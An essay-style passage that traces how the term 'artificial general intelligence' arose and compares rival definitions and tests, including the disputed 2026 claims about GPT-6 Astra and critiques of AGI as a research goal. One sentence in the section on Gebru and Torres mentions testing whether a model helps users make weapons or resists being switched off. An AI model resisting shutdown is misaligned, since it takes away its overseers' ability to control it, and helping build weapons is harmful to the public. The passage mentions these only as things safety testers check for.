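ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave the term a far larger audience. In 2023 Microsoft researchers wrote that GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, showed "sparks" of AGI. In May 2024 OpenAI said that it was training a model that would bring new capabilities on the "path to AGI". Scientific American reported that by that year the term was appearing increasingly often in press releases, interviews and computer science papers. The report is believable, but the magazine gave no figures, so it does not show how steep the rise was or whether it began with ChatGPT.

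Wider use also changed what people meant by the term. Wang and Voss helped establish it as a name for research outside the mainstream, but the mainstream then adopted it for systems that both men consider a different kind of thing. Wang complains that, under the influence of the media and large companies, many people now equate AGI with large language models and have never heard of other approaches. Voss told Morhardt that such models are not and will not become AGI, because training fixes them in advance and they cannot keep learning as people do.

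### Why this term won

Gubrud published the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, but it did not catch on, so the wording alone cannot explain its later success. Goertzel's circle added a book, a mailing list, an annual conference and people who called themselves AGI researchers. The comparison is imperfect, because Gubrud was also writing for a different audience and did not abbreviate the phrase.

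The best-documented reason for wanting a new term was to distinguish the idea from narrow AI. Legg points out that "advanced AI" would not have made that distinction, because AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is very advanced and very narrow. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the term appealed to researchers who thought, after projects such as the chess machine Deep Blue, that their colleagues had lost sight of the field's original goal. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, also says the term was originally meant to mark the contrast with narrow AI. She adds that its vagueness did little harm while AGI was far away, since listeners needed only a rough idea of the direction. This may be why the term spread so far without an agreed definition.

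Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that "AGI" was a pejorative that split researchers into those doing meaningful work and everybody else, although much of the "narrow" work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped to advance machine intelligence. Wang's introduction gives her some support. Many AGI researchers, it explains, added the "G" to set themselves apart from work that had "co-opted the 'AI' label in an undesirable way", so the term made much the same point as "Real AI", though more politely.

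The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel meant by "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel's 2011 post gives two objections to the older term. First, the opposite of "strong" is "weak", which is needlessly rude about other people's systems and describes Deep Blue poorly. Kurzweil instead contrasted strong AI with narrow AI, but "strong" and "narrow" are not opposites. Second, "strong AI" had an older meaning in philosophy. Goertzel's own summary shows how muddled that meaning had become, since he attributes strong AI to Searle as a hypothesis, although Searle named the view in order to refute it.

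No comparable record exists of anyone rejecting "human-level AI", so the reasons for its decline have to be inferred. The term had distinguished supporters and at least one workshop at a major conference, but no annual meeting, journal or society of its own. Its abbreviation, HLAI, is awkward to say. "AGI" adds one letter to the familiar "AI", which Goertzel thinks made it immediately comprehensible to technical people. He says that all three words in the term are bad but that it has served its "sociological function".

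The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) served partly to help people recognise one another. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in August 2022 that AGI felt like "a shibboleth" for telling who was in or out of a group, according to a quotation on the blog New Savanna. Researchers who had hidden their ambitions from colleagues could use such a word to find others who shared them.

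Goertzel and Klein promoted AGI partly to raise funds, and at first raised very little. Two decades later, some of the best-funded companies in the world were using the term for their goal, and Gopnik called it "a very good marketing slogan". The companies' wealth and publicity probably did more to spread the term than the conferences had, but it was already in use when they adopted it. One of its inventors had helped to found DeepMind, and people who expected AGI to be built had been using the term for more than a decade when OpenAI wrote its charter.

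Goertzel believes his efforts had a serious impact, but concedes that nobody can tell how AI would have developed without them. Wang notes that between about 2004 and 2007, mainstream AI researchers were also calling for a return to general-purpose systems, more or less independently of the AGI group. Some name for this old goal would probably have come back into use in those years anyway, and with different organisers it might well have been "human-level AI".

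## How one term came to have many definitions

Shane Legg proposed the term "artificial general intelligence" around 2002 without defining it, so people who later needed a definition wrote their own. Legg wanted a quantity he could study mathematically, and OpenAI wanted a statement of purpose. Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted to grade chatbots already in use, and a group that included a specialist in human mental testing wanted an exam. Because the definitions were written for different purposes, the same system can meet one and not another.

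### General ability across environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a program that plays a game. Their formula gives each agent a single score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

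- π is the agent.
- μ is one environment, a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could run.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference computer.
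- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the agent's intelligence.

In effect, the agent is tested in every possible environment, and simpler environments count for more. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 2^(−10), or 1/1,024. One that needs 20 bits has a weight of 1/1,048,576, about a thousand times less.

The formula gives higher scores to agents that do well in many environments. Halden, the imaginary catalyst designer, would do well in a few and badly in the rest, so its score would be low. But the formula has no threshold at which an agent becomes an AGI. A typical person's score could not serve as the threshold in practice, because nobody can calculate that score or the agent's. Both depend on the length of the shortest program, and no general procedure exists for finding it.

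The choice of reference computer is another problem, since a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, someone free to choose the computer could make almost any single environment determine nearly the whole score. One proposed remedy is to allow only the computer with the fewest internal states. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The measure shows that general ability can be defined precisely, but a journalist could not use it to decide whether a new model was AGI.

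### Economic work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This resembles Nils Nilsson's employment test, which requires systems to perform acceptably in the jobs that people ordinarily do. OpenAI's definition is looser because it covers only "most" work, but stricter because the systems must outperform people and do so with little supervision.

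Almost every word of the charter's definition leaves a choice open. "Most" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. The charter doesn't exclude physical work, so an AI that could do everything in an office might still not meet the definition, depending on how much weight jobs such as plumbing and nursing are given. The standard can also change while the wording stays the same. Once machines do a kind of work cheaply, its price falls, so it makes up less of what the economy pays for.

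As with Nilsson's test, employment figures can't settle the matter.

### Levels of performance and breadth

By 2023 chatbots could attempt almost any written task but did many of them badly, so it was hard to give a yes-or-no answer about whether they were AGI. That year Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", by analogy with the standard levels of driving automation. They rated systems on generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and on performance, defined as "the depth of an AI system's capabilities" (quoted in Blili-Hamelin et al.).

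Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) set out the thresholds in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. A "Competent" system performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at or above the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system at or above the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system has to meet the threshold for its rating on most tasks. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, counted as Virtuoso Narrow AI, and Halden would be Superhuman Narrow AI. The general systems of around 2024 were rated only "Emerging AGI", the lowest rating above no AI.

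That label was easy to misread. Someone could accurately report either that Google DeepMind had classed ChatGPT as a kind of AGI or that it had found no competent AGI anywhere. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the 2023 verdict as "Competent" narrow AI and no level of AGI, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report it differently.

Morris and colleagues' framework had many levels of performance but only two of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection to this and their alternative, five levels of generality based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are. The framework also did not include a fixed set of tasks, so two careful people could still rate the same system differently.

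Google DeepMind has since drawn more on psychology. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) presents Levels of AGI as a first step and proposes a list of the human mental abilities that an AGI should match. It criticizes existing tests for covering too little of human cognition and for comparing machines with people too loosely. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Legg was again one of the researchers.

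### A human cognitive profile

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, defined AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least equal those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by giving people many different tests and working out which results tend to rise and fall together. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and divides those into narrower ones. One standard version has sixteen broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones because they wanted to test only the mind.

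From the rest they made ten domains worth ten points each, and they tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Domain (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
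| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

A score of 100% means AGI. The zeros for memory storage come from tasks such as repeating a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Users can partly get around this by pasting everything relevant into each new request. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they make a system look more general than it is, since pasting becomes slow and expensive when a job takes weeks.

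The scores are less exact than they look. The definition specifies kinds of task and gives sample questions, and people grade the answers by hand, so graders may reach different totals. Many well-educated adults would also struggle to get full marks, since the sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, an improper integral and the aims of the Congress of Vienna. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas, not just someone with a degree.

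They have been slow to test newer models. In August 2026 the definition's official website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still relied on the 2025 scores. No published total exists for the models central to the 2026 argument about whether AGI has arrived.

### Jagged ability and the trouble with averages

GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage. An average conceals jagged ability of this kind.

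Suppose a system called Tern earns full marks in seven of ten equally weighted domains and nothing in long-term memory storage, visual processing or auditory processing, for a total of 70%. (This is simplified, because some of the working memory tests also require sight and hearing.) A second system, Plover, also scores 70% by earning seven points out of ten in every domain. Plover can attempt any task but makes mistakes in every domain. Tern answers written questions almost perfectly, but it can't read a chart or remember the next morning who employs it.

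Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They note that a system with 90% overall but 0% for memory storage would in effect have amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. They also compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, but in an average, a strong part can make up for a missing one. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give Plover 70% and Tern zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different way of combining the scores because arithmetic means can hide imbalances between domains.

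Lowering the score for every gap can understate a person's intelligence. Helen Keller could neither see nor hear, yet she took a university degree and wrote books. She would have scored close to zero in two domains, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the domains equal weight to favour breadth, and say that other weightings could be reasonable. Under equal weights, losing one's hearing lowers the score as much as losing the ability to reason about anything new.

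The total also hides strengths, because each domain is capped at ten points. A model that proves new theorems scores no higher in mathematics than one that can do calculus.

The other definitions would treat Tern differently:

- Legg and Hutter's formula would give it a number that nobody can calculate. Blindness need not matter, because observations can arrive as plain symbols. Forgetting would cost it reward wherever an early lesson pays off much later.
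- Under OpenAI's charter the answer depends on how employers organise work. Tern would probably fail if it had to take over existing jobs, many of which require sight or months of acquaintance with a client. It might pass if companies could break most valuable work into written tasks that come with full notes.
- Under Levels of AGI, seven domains out of ten might count as "most tasks". But full marks only show that Tern equals a well-educated adult, while the "Competent" level compares it with people skilled at each task. Morris and colleagues also expected a general system to learn new skills, and Tern can't keep any.
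- Hendrycks and colleagues would say that it isn't AGI, because it falls 30 points short.

Nobody in this example disagrees about anything that Tern can do.

A single word such as "general" can't summarise a real system's results across different tests. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. They include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages aren't on a common scale, since people might also find one test harder than another.

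Reliability is uneven as well. According to Huxiu's Chinese article *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) ("GPT-6 is much more capable, but the industry still has no consensus on AGI"), Astra can work alone for about 12 hours on tasks that it completes half the time, but for only 70 minutes on tasks that it completes four times out of five. The article also describes an AI that ran a San Francisco shop by itself. It fell behind on the rent, granted staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

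### The claims that AGI has arrived

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are now generally intelligent. They argued that current AI can do many of the clever things people do, across many subjects, and that Alan Turing would have been satisfied.

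*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a personal website, complains that Chen and colleagues shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The shift matters because many people now expect an AGI to have more than general intelligence. The reply also calls the question itself a bigger problem than the details of the argument.

The larger dispute began on 3 September, when OpenAI released Astra. Greg Brockman, its president, ended a briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that AGI no longer affected OpenAI's agreement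 with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less guarded. He announced on 6 September that AGI had arrived and mentioned that the model had been trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. Huang plainly did, though that isn't evidence that he was wrong. Marcus's more damaging complaint, quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, was that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The AGI Society, which grew out of Ben Goertzel's conferences, likewise found that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

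Some of the replies concerned facts. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. People can check that by trying. But such failures would rule Astra out as an AGI only under definitions that require every human mental ability. A system could fail a child's puzzle and still outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is the standard in OpenAI's definition. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that the claims about Astra fail by that definition. This is also a factual question, but it is much harder to check.

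There is also a factual question about which system people are judging. Within days of these announcements, OpenAI disclosed its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model found the proof, while Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The proof is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI can do than of what Astra can do.

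No amount of testing would settle some other disagreements. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI came with the first large language models, because predicting text requires broad knowledge and lets people ask a model for almost anything. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, contrasts this with the view of Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, who thinks that a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to train on the whole internet or use so much computing power. Agüera y Arcas could accept everything Bach says about how these models learn and still disagree with him about whether "general" describes only the range of things a system can do or also how little data and computing power it needed to learn them.

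Agüera y Arcas also complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. For example, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues record a definition that requires an AGI to perform all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans", a standard no human meets.

Forrester, a consultancy, declared that AGI had arrived, using criteria it had published in August 2025. Publishing them first was sensible because it made it harder to choose a definition to fit the result. But Forrester's general definition of AGI requires software that acts autonomously across domains, while its first stage, "competent AGI", requires only work in a specific domain under close supervision. Astra met the easier standard, and Forrester then used the harder standard's name, AGI. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts to make AGI harder to achieve. He helped write the 2025 definition with Hendrycks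 but answered Huang with a different test, ten demanding tasks he had set with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage regard success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

Huxiu also argues that the disagreement itself proves AGI hasn't arrived, because its arrival would end the argument. That doesn't follow, since people who use different definitions can go on arguing after a system has met one, or even most, of those definitions.

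ARC Prize runs a series of puzzle tests based on the ideas of François Chollet. In 2019 he argued that high scores on familiar tasks show skill, which developers can produce with enough training data, and that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In ARC-AGI-3, the player explores unfamiliar games without instructions. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

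Even this leaves decisions about wording. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. Whether that software is part of "the system" is partly a matter of convention. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game attempted, so although Astra was efficient in actions, it probably wasn't in money. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but didn't claim that Astra was AGI. When it launched the test, it had said that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI.

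### A framework for judging the definitions

DAF-AGI, a framework from 2026, evaluates definitions of AGI instead of AI systems. Its author asks whether independent, competent people could use a definition to settle whether a particular system is AGI. Each definition receives a rating of low, partial or high on five criteria:

- operationalisability, or whether the definition comes with a test that a system could fail and other people could repeat;
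- generality, or whether it requires breadth over areas fixed in advance, or success in unfamiliar conditions;
- autonomy, or whether it states clearly if the system has to act by itself (either answer is acceptable);
- reference standard, or whether it specifies which humans, or what other standard, the system has to match;
- stability, or whether the same rule will mean the same thing later, with a record of any changes.

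The author refuses to add the ratings up, for much the same reason that Tern's 70% is uninformative.

| Definition | Test | Generality | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats humans at many tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| OpenAI's charter | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Levels of AGI | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | high | high | partial | high | partial |
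| Chollet and ARC | high | high | partial | high | partial |

Legg and Hutter's measure isn't among them. The high rating for the Hendrycks test seems generous, since its graders may legitimately reach different totals. The author also concedes that a test designed for people may measure something else in a machine.

The framework's main example is the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the first definition in the table could support this claim. Judging it by the charter's definition requires evidence about a wide range of jobs. Levels of AGI classifies current systems as "Emerging", and the claim fails under the last two definitions. The claim uses the well-educated adult standard from Hendrycks and colleagues but omits their requirement that a system match that adult in every domain.

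This is a useful diagnosis of a common argument, but the author made it easier by writing both the claim, which nobody in particular had advanced, and the first definition, which combined phrases in circulation. That definition's low ratings partly reflect how it was written. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the test. Astra's results have made that evidence out of date, and someone who repeated the exercise now might reach a different result using Chollet's definition.

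Alongside the ratings, the author asks who wrote a definition, what they stand to gain, who decides that a system has met it, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change it. OpenAI wrote its charter and could benefit from announcing AGI, which attracts investors, or from denying it, which may keep regulators away. The charter assigns nobody to decide. Google DeepMind devised Levels of AGI and did the first ratings. Hendrycks and colleagues took their theory from psychologists with no stake in AI, but they chose the weights and did the scoring themselves. The author treats such facts as reasons for outside checks, not as proof that a definition is wrong.

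The audit is meant partly for governments that adopt definitions from abroad. A country that regulates by an imported threshold also accepts the decisions of whoever can revise it. The author wants such countries to be able to dispute the threshold and refuse revisions. The framework's term for this ability is "definitional sovereignty."

DAF-AGI can show that two people who disagree about whether Astra is AGI are using different definitions, or that a definition they share is too vague to settle the question. It can't show which definition is right or whether Astra is AGI. So far its author has supplied all the ratings, and nobody has checked whether a second person would give the same ones. Most of the table's columns don't apply to researchers who don't want a single definition of AGI, because they offer no threshold to rate.

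## Why people keep or reject a term they cannot define

Companies, investors, governments and their critics all use "artificial general intelligence" without agreeing on what it means. Some of them benefit from the disagreement, while others think it does so much harm that researchers should stop treating AGI as their goal.

### What people gain from an undefined term

Rivals can share a goal if it is loosely defined. Ben Goertzel's AGI conferences, for example, were open to researchers with rival methods. Journalists can likewise describe OpenAI and Google DeepMind as racing to AGI, although the companies define it differently. If each company described only its own detailed target, it would be harder to say what the race was about or who was ahead.

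A term without a fixed definition can let funders back a research direction without choosing a product. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) reports that SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI in April 2025, a record for a private technology start-up, with AGI research as an explicit aim. The paper also cites earlier research on hype, which found that technologies with vague uses recover more easily from disappointment than narrowly defined ones such as insulin. A company whose AI disappoints lawyers can still promise to transform medicine, whereas the makers of a new insulin have little else to promise if it doesn't lower blood sugar.

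People can also rescue failed predictions by choosing a definition afterwards. An executive who predicts AGI by the end of 2027 can, when the date arrives, announce success under an easy definition or ask for more time under a hard one. A sceptic who predicted that AGI would not arrive by then can raise the standard so that the machine still falls short.

This doesn't protect a field forever, because people can see that research has failed without defining intelligence. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) recounts that funders cut back AI research in the United States after the ALPAC report of 1966 and in Britain after the Lighthill report of 1973, both of which found great enthusiasm and poor results. In the 1980s the US government spent a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which failed even by its own standards, according to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*.

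### Essentially contested concepts

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie described a group of concepts, including art, democracy and social justice, that people keep arguing about without agreeing on a definition. Two people who disagree about whether a picture is in oils or tempera normally agree on what "oils" means, but if they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they probably disagree about what a work of art is. Each can give good reasons without ever convincing the other.

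Gallie imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points, no judges and no end of season. The champions are whoever plays best. One team concentrates on speed and another on direction. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" and try to win over the others, so they are arguing about what good play is as well as who plays well.

He gave five conditions that define an essentially contested concept, and AGI meets most of them:

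- The term credits something with a valued achievement. Companies announce AGI as a triumph. People who fear it may not value it, but they can still regard it as an extraordinary feat of engineering.
- The achievement has several parts. For AGI these include reasoning, memory and learning.
- People can reasonably rank the parts differently. Someone who cares most about breadth will prefer Plover, the imaginary system that is fairly good at everything, to Tern, which is excellent at most things and incapable of the rest.
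- Changing circumstances can alter what counts as the achievement, in ways nobody can predict. Winning at chess, for example, no longer counts as a sign of general intelligence.
- Each side knows that others use the term differently, and defends its own use against theirs. AI researchers do this constantly, but plenty of people who read about AGI in the news have no idea that its meaning is in dispute.

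These conditions can also be met when people use one word for two different things and only think they disagree, so Gallie added two more. All sides must derive their use of the term from an original example whose authority they accept, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or develop what that example achieved.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds that "general intelligence" has several of the features Gallie attributed to essentially contested concepts, but leaves open whether the term's users share an original example. This gap matters because Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, treats a shared original example as the key to Gallie's whole theory. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, describes the original example as "a common ancestor each claims to represent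 truly".

The human mind is the obvious candidate for the example behind "AGI", since most definitions compare machines with people. Gallie did not require a precise example, and for "democracy" he accepted a long, loose tradition of revolts and reforms. But Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formula does not mention people, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that people have general intelligence at all. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of paid work and François Chollet defines it in terms of learning, so people using these two definitions may be discussing different machines, in which case they need two terms rather than further argument.

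AGI therefore fits Gallie's theory only in part. "Intelligence" by itself fits better. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) calls it a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. The paper argues that people disagree about AGI because they value different things, and that this disagreement is inherent to the subject rather than a fault. One of its examples is Google DeepMind researchers' decision to leave physical tasks out of Levels of AGI. Physical tasks are no harder to test than mental ones, so leaving them out reflects a view about which abilities matter.

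That explains why definitions differ, but people can still settle on one. Health is a thick concept too, and hospitals still agree on a temperature that counts as a fever, because the cut-off serves a limited purpose and nobody treats it as a full measure of health.

Gallie's defence of contested concepts also has a limit. Rivalry between definitions of AGI has produced some useful tests, including Chollet's puzzles and the cognitive profile by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. But Gallie warned that such a rivalry could do more harm than good, for example if the players and supporters in his illustration ruined themselves by neglecting their proper business. Critics of the term AGI think the rivalry over its definition already does more harm than good.

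### Names that assume what has to be shown

The computer scientist Drew McDermott made an early version of this complaint in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). Researchers of the time gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", and McDermott called these easily remembered labels "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question", he wrote, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He recommended calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood anything. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* revived McDermott's phrase, and *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the passage.

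"AGI" is harmless by this standard when it names a goal, because it makes no claim about any existing program. It becomes a problem when someone applies it to a product. If OpenAI had called its model G0034 instead of GPT-6 Astra, the model's results on unfamiliar games would be just as impressive, but Greg Brockman's audience would have learned nothing from "Welcome to the G0034 era".

Test names can mislead in the same way. A reader who sees a near-perfect score on a test called ARC-AGI-3 could easily conclude that the model is nearly AGI, though ARC Prize itself doesn't claim that.

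McDermott conceded that people in other fields would turn out to have equally bad faults, and that most AI researchers did good work anyway. Anyone can easily check his observation about naming by comparing what a program does with what its parts are called. Showing that such names deceive people is harder and would take experiments on readers.

### The ideology behind the goal

In 2024, Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, published a broader attack that made a practical argument about safety and a historical one about motives.

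According to the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, the practical argument is that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific use, but nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety. Engineers know what load a bridge has to bear, but nobody knows the equivalent for a machine that is supposed to do anything anywhere. The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* reports a talk in which Gebru called for "well-scoped, well-defined systems" and described trying to build AGI as inherently unsafe.

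This is a strong objection to any company that promises "safe AGI", because nobody can certify AGI as safe without specifying what it is. It is a weaker objection to testing particular models. Testers can check whether a model helps its user to make a weapon, or resists attempts to switch it off, without deciding whether it is AGI. Aguilera Briones wants an agreed definition before people apply AGI clauses in contracts and laws, but accepts that research on how systems behave and what risks they pose can proceed without the label. Testing is still difficult because the models have such a wide range of uses, whatever they are called.

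For the same reason, dropping the term would not remove the risks that people use it to discuss. I. J. Good wrote about the danger of extermination in 1959, almost four decades before anyone used the term. This argument applies to people who only want a different word, but not to Gebru, who wants companies to build different things.

The historical argument concerns a group of beliefs that Gebru and Torres call TESCREAL. The acronym stands for transhumanism (using technology to enhance people), extropianism and cosmism (creating new kinds of minds and spreading them through space), singularitarianism (expecting superhuman intelligence fairly soon), rationalism (a community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism (using evidence to do as much good as possible) and longtermism (giving great moral weight to the distant future). *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's institute, DAIR,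 summarises their argument that the values behind much of the push for AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which tried to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children. They also argue that many of that movement's prejudices survive among people building AGI, and that the systems these people build harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

This account fits some of the term's history, such as Bruce Klein's hope that AGI would lead to human immortality. It fits badly with Mark Gubrud's worry about an arms race and Legg's wish for a contrast with narrow AI. The companies also have a profit motive for building AGI. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres grants that profit drives Microsoft and Google but considers the ideology just as integral. Investment figures can't show which motive matters more, because either would lead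 a company to spend the money.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the acronym points to assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both expect AI to determine much of the future. But Brennan objects that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all, when an effective altruist may worry about AI without supporting human enhancement. On this view, the real dispute is factual, because whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone within thirty years.

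Brennan is persuasive about why people choose different priorities, but this doesn't show whether existing AI systems harm marginalised groups, which researchers can investigate by studying the systems. The link to eugenics depends on how one interprets texts and traces influence. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about it, a goal's origins don't determine whether it is worth pursuing.

### The case against AGI as the field's main goal

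In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, their paper of 2025, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues leave aside where the goal came from and ask what it does to research. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- *Illusion of Consensus*: people use the same term and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- *Supercharging Bad Science*: a vague aim leads to experiments whose conclusions nobody could refute.
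- *Presuming Value-Neutrality*: researchers treat a political or ethical choice as a technical one.
- *Goal Lottery*: money, fashion or luck selects a goal that has little merit, such as the top score on a popular test.
- *Generality Debt*: developers call a system "general" and put off deciding what it is for.
- *Normalized Exclusion*: experts from other fields, and the people whom a system will affect, have no say in its goals.

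"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" recommends that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals by many methods, and include more disciplines and communities in choosing those goals. For example, computing power could go to a wider range of projects instead of mostly to AGI.

The paper gives good evidence that the traps exist. Image recognition software was still confusing Black people with gorillas more than eight years after users first exposed the problem, and researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's AI, for decades. But these examples don't show that talk of AGI makes the traps worse, because image recognition is narrow AI and most of the neglect of deep learning came before many researchers used the term AGI. A better test would compare studies that invoke AGI with similar ones that don't. Until someone does this, the paper's central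 claim is a plausible inference.

The pursuit of AGI has also sometimes added variety to the field. When most researchers worked on narrow problems, those who called themselves AGI researchers were a neglected minority. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' objection applies better now that the richest companies have adopted the same goal.

They consider the reply that researchers should keep the goal and define it better, and admit they can't rule this out. They reject it mainly because people want AGI as a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals, and because "intelligence" and "generality" sound so promising that even a careful definition would feed hype. If the field must have one overarching goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings". That is at least as vague as AGI, since people disagree more about what benefits human beings than about what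 counts as general intelligence. Its advantage is that it makes the disagreement about values obvious, and they want to handle that disagreement through democratic deliberation.

Defenders of vague terms can point out that other sciences have managed without defining their central terms. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observe that psychologists have studied intelligence for generations without agreeing on what it is, but cite this as a reason to distrust AI researchers who claim to measure it. Genetics is a better example for the defenders. Biologists used the word "gene" for more than thirty years before anyone showed that genes were made of DNA, but they could cross plants or flies, count the offspring and agree on what they had found. AGI researchers have neither a full definition nor a shared method of this kind.

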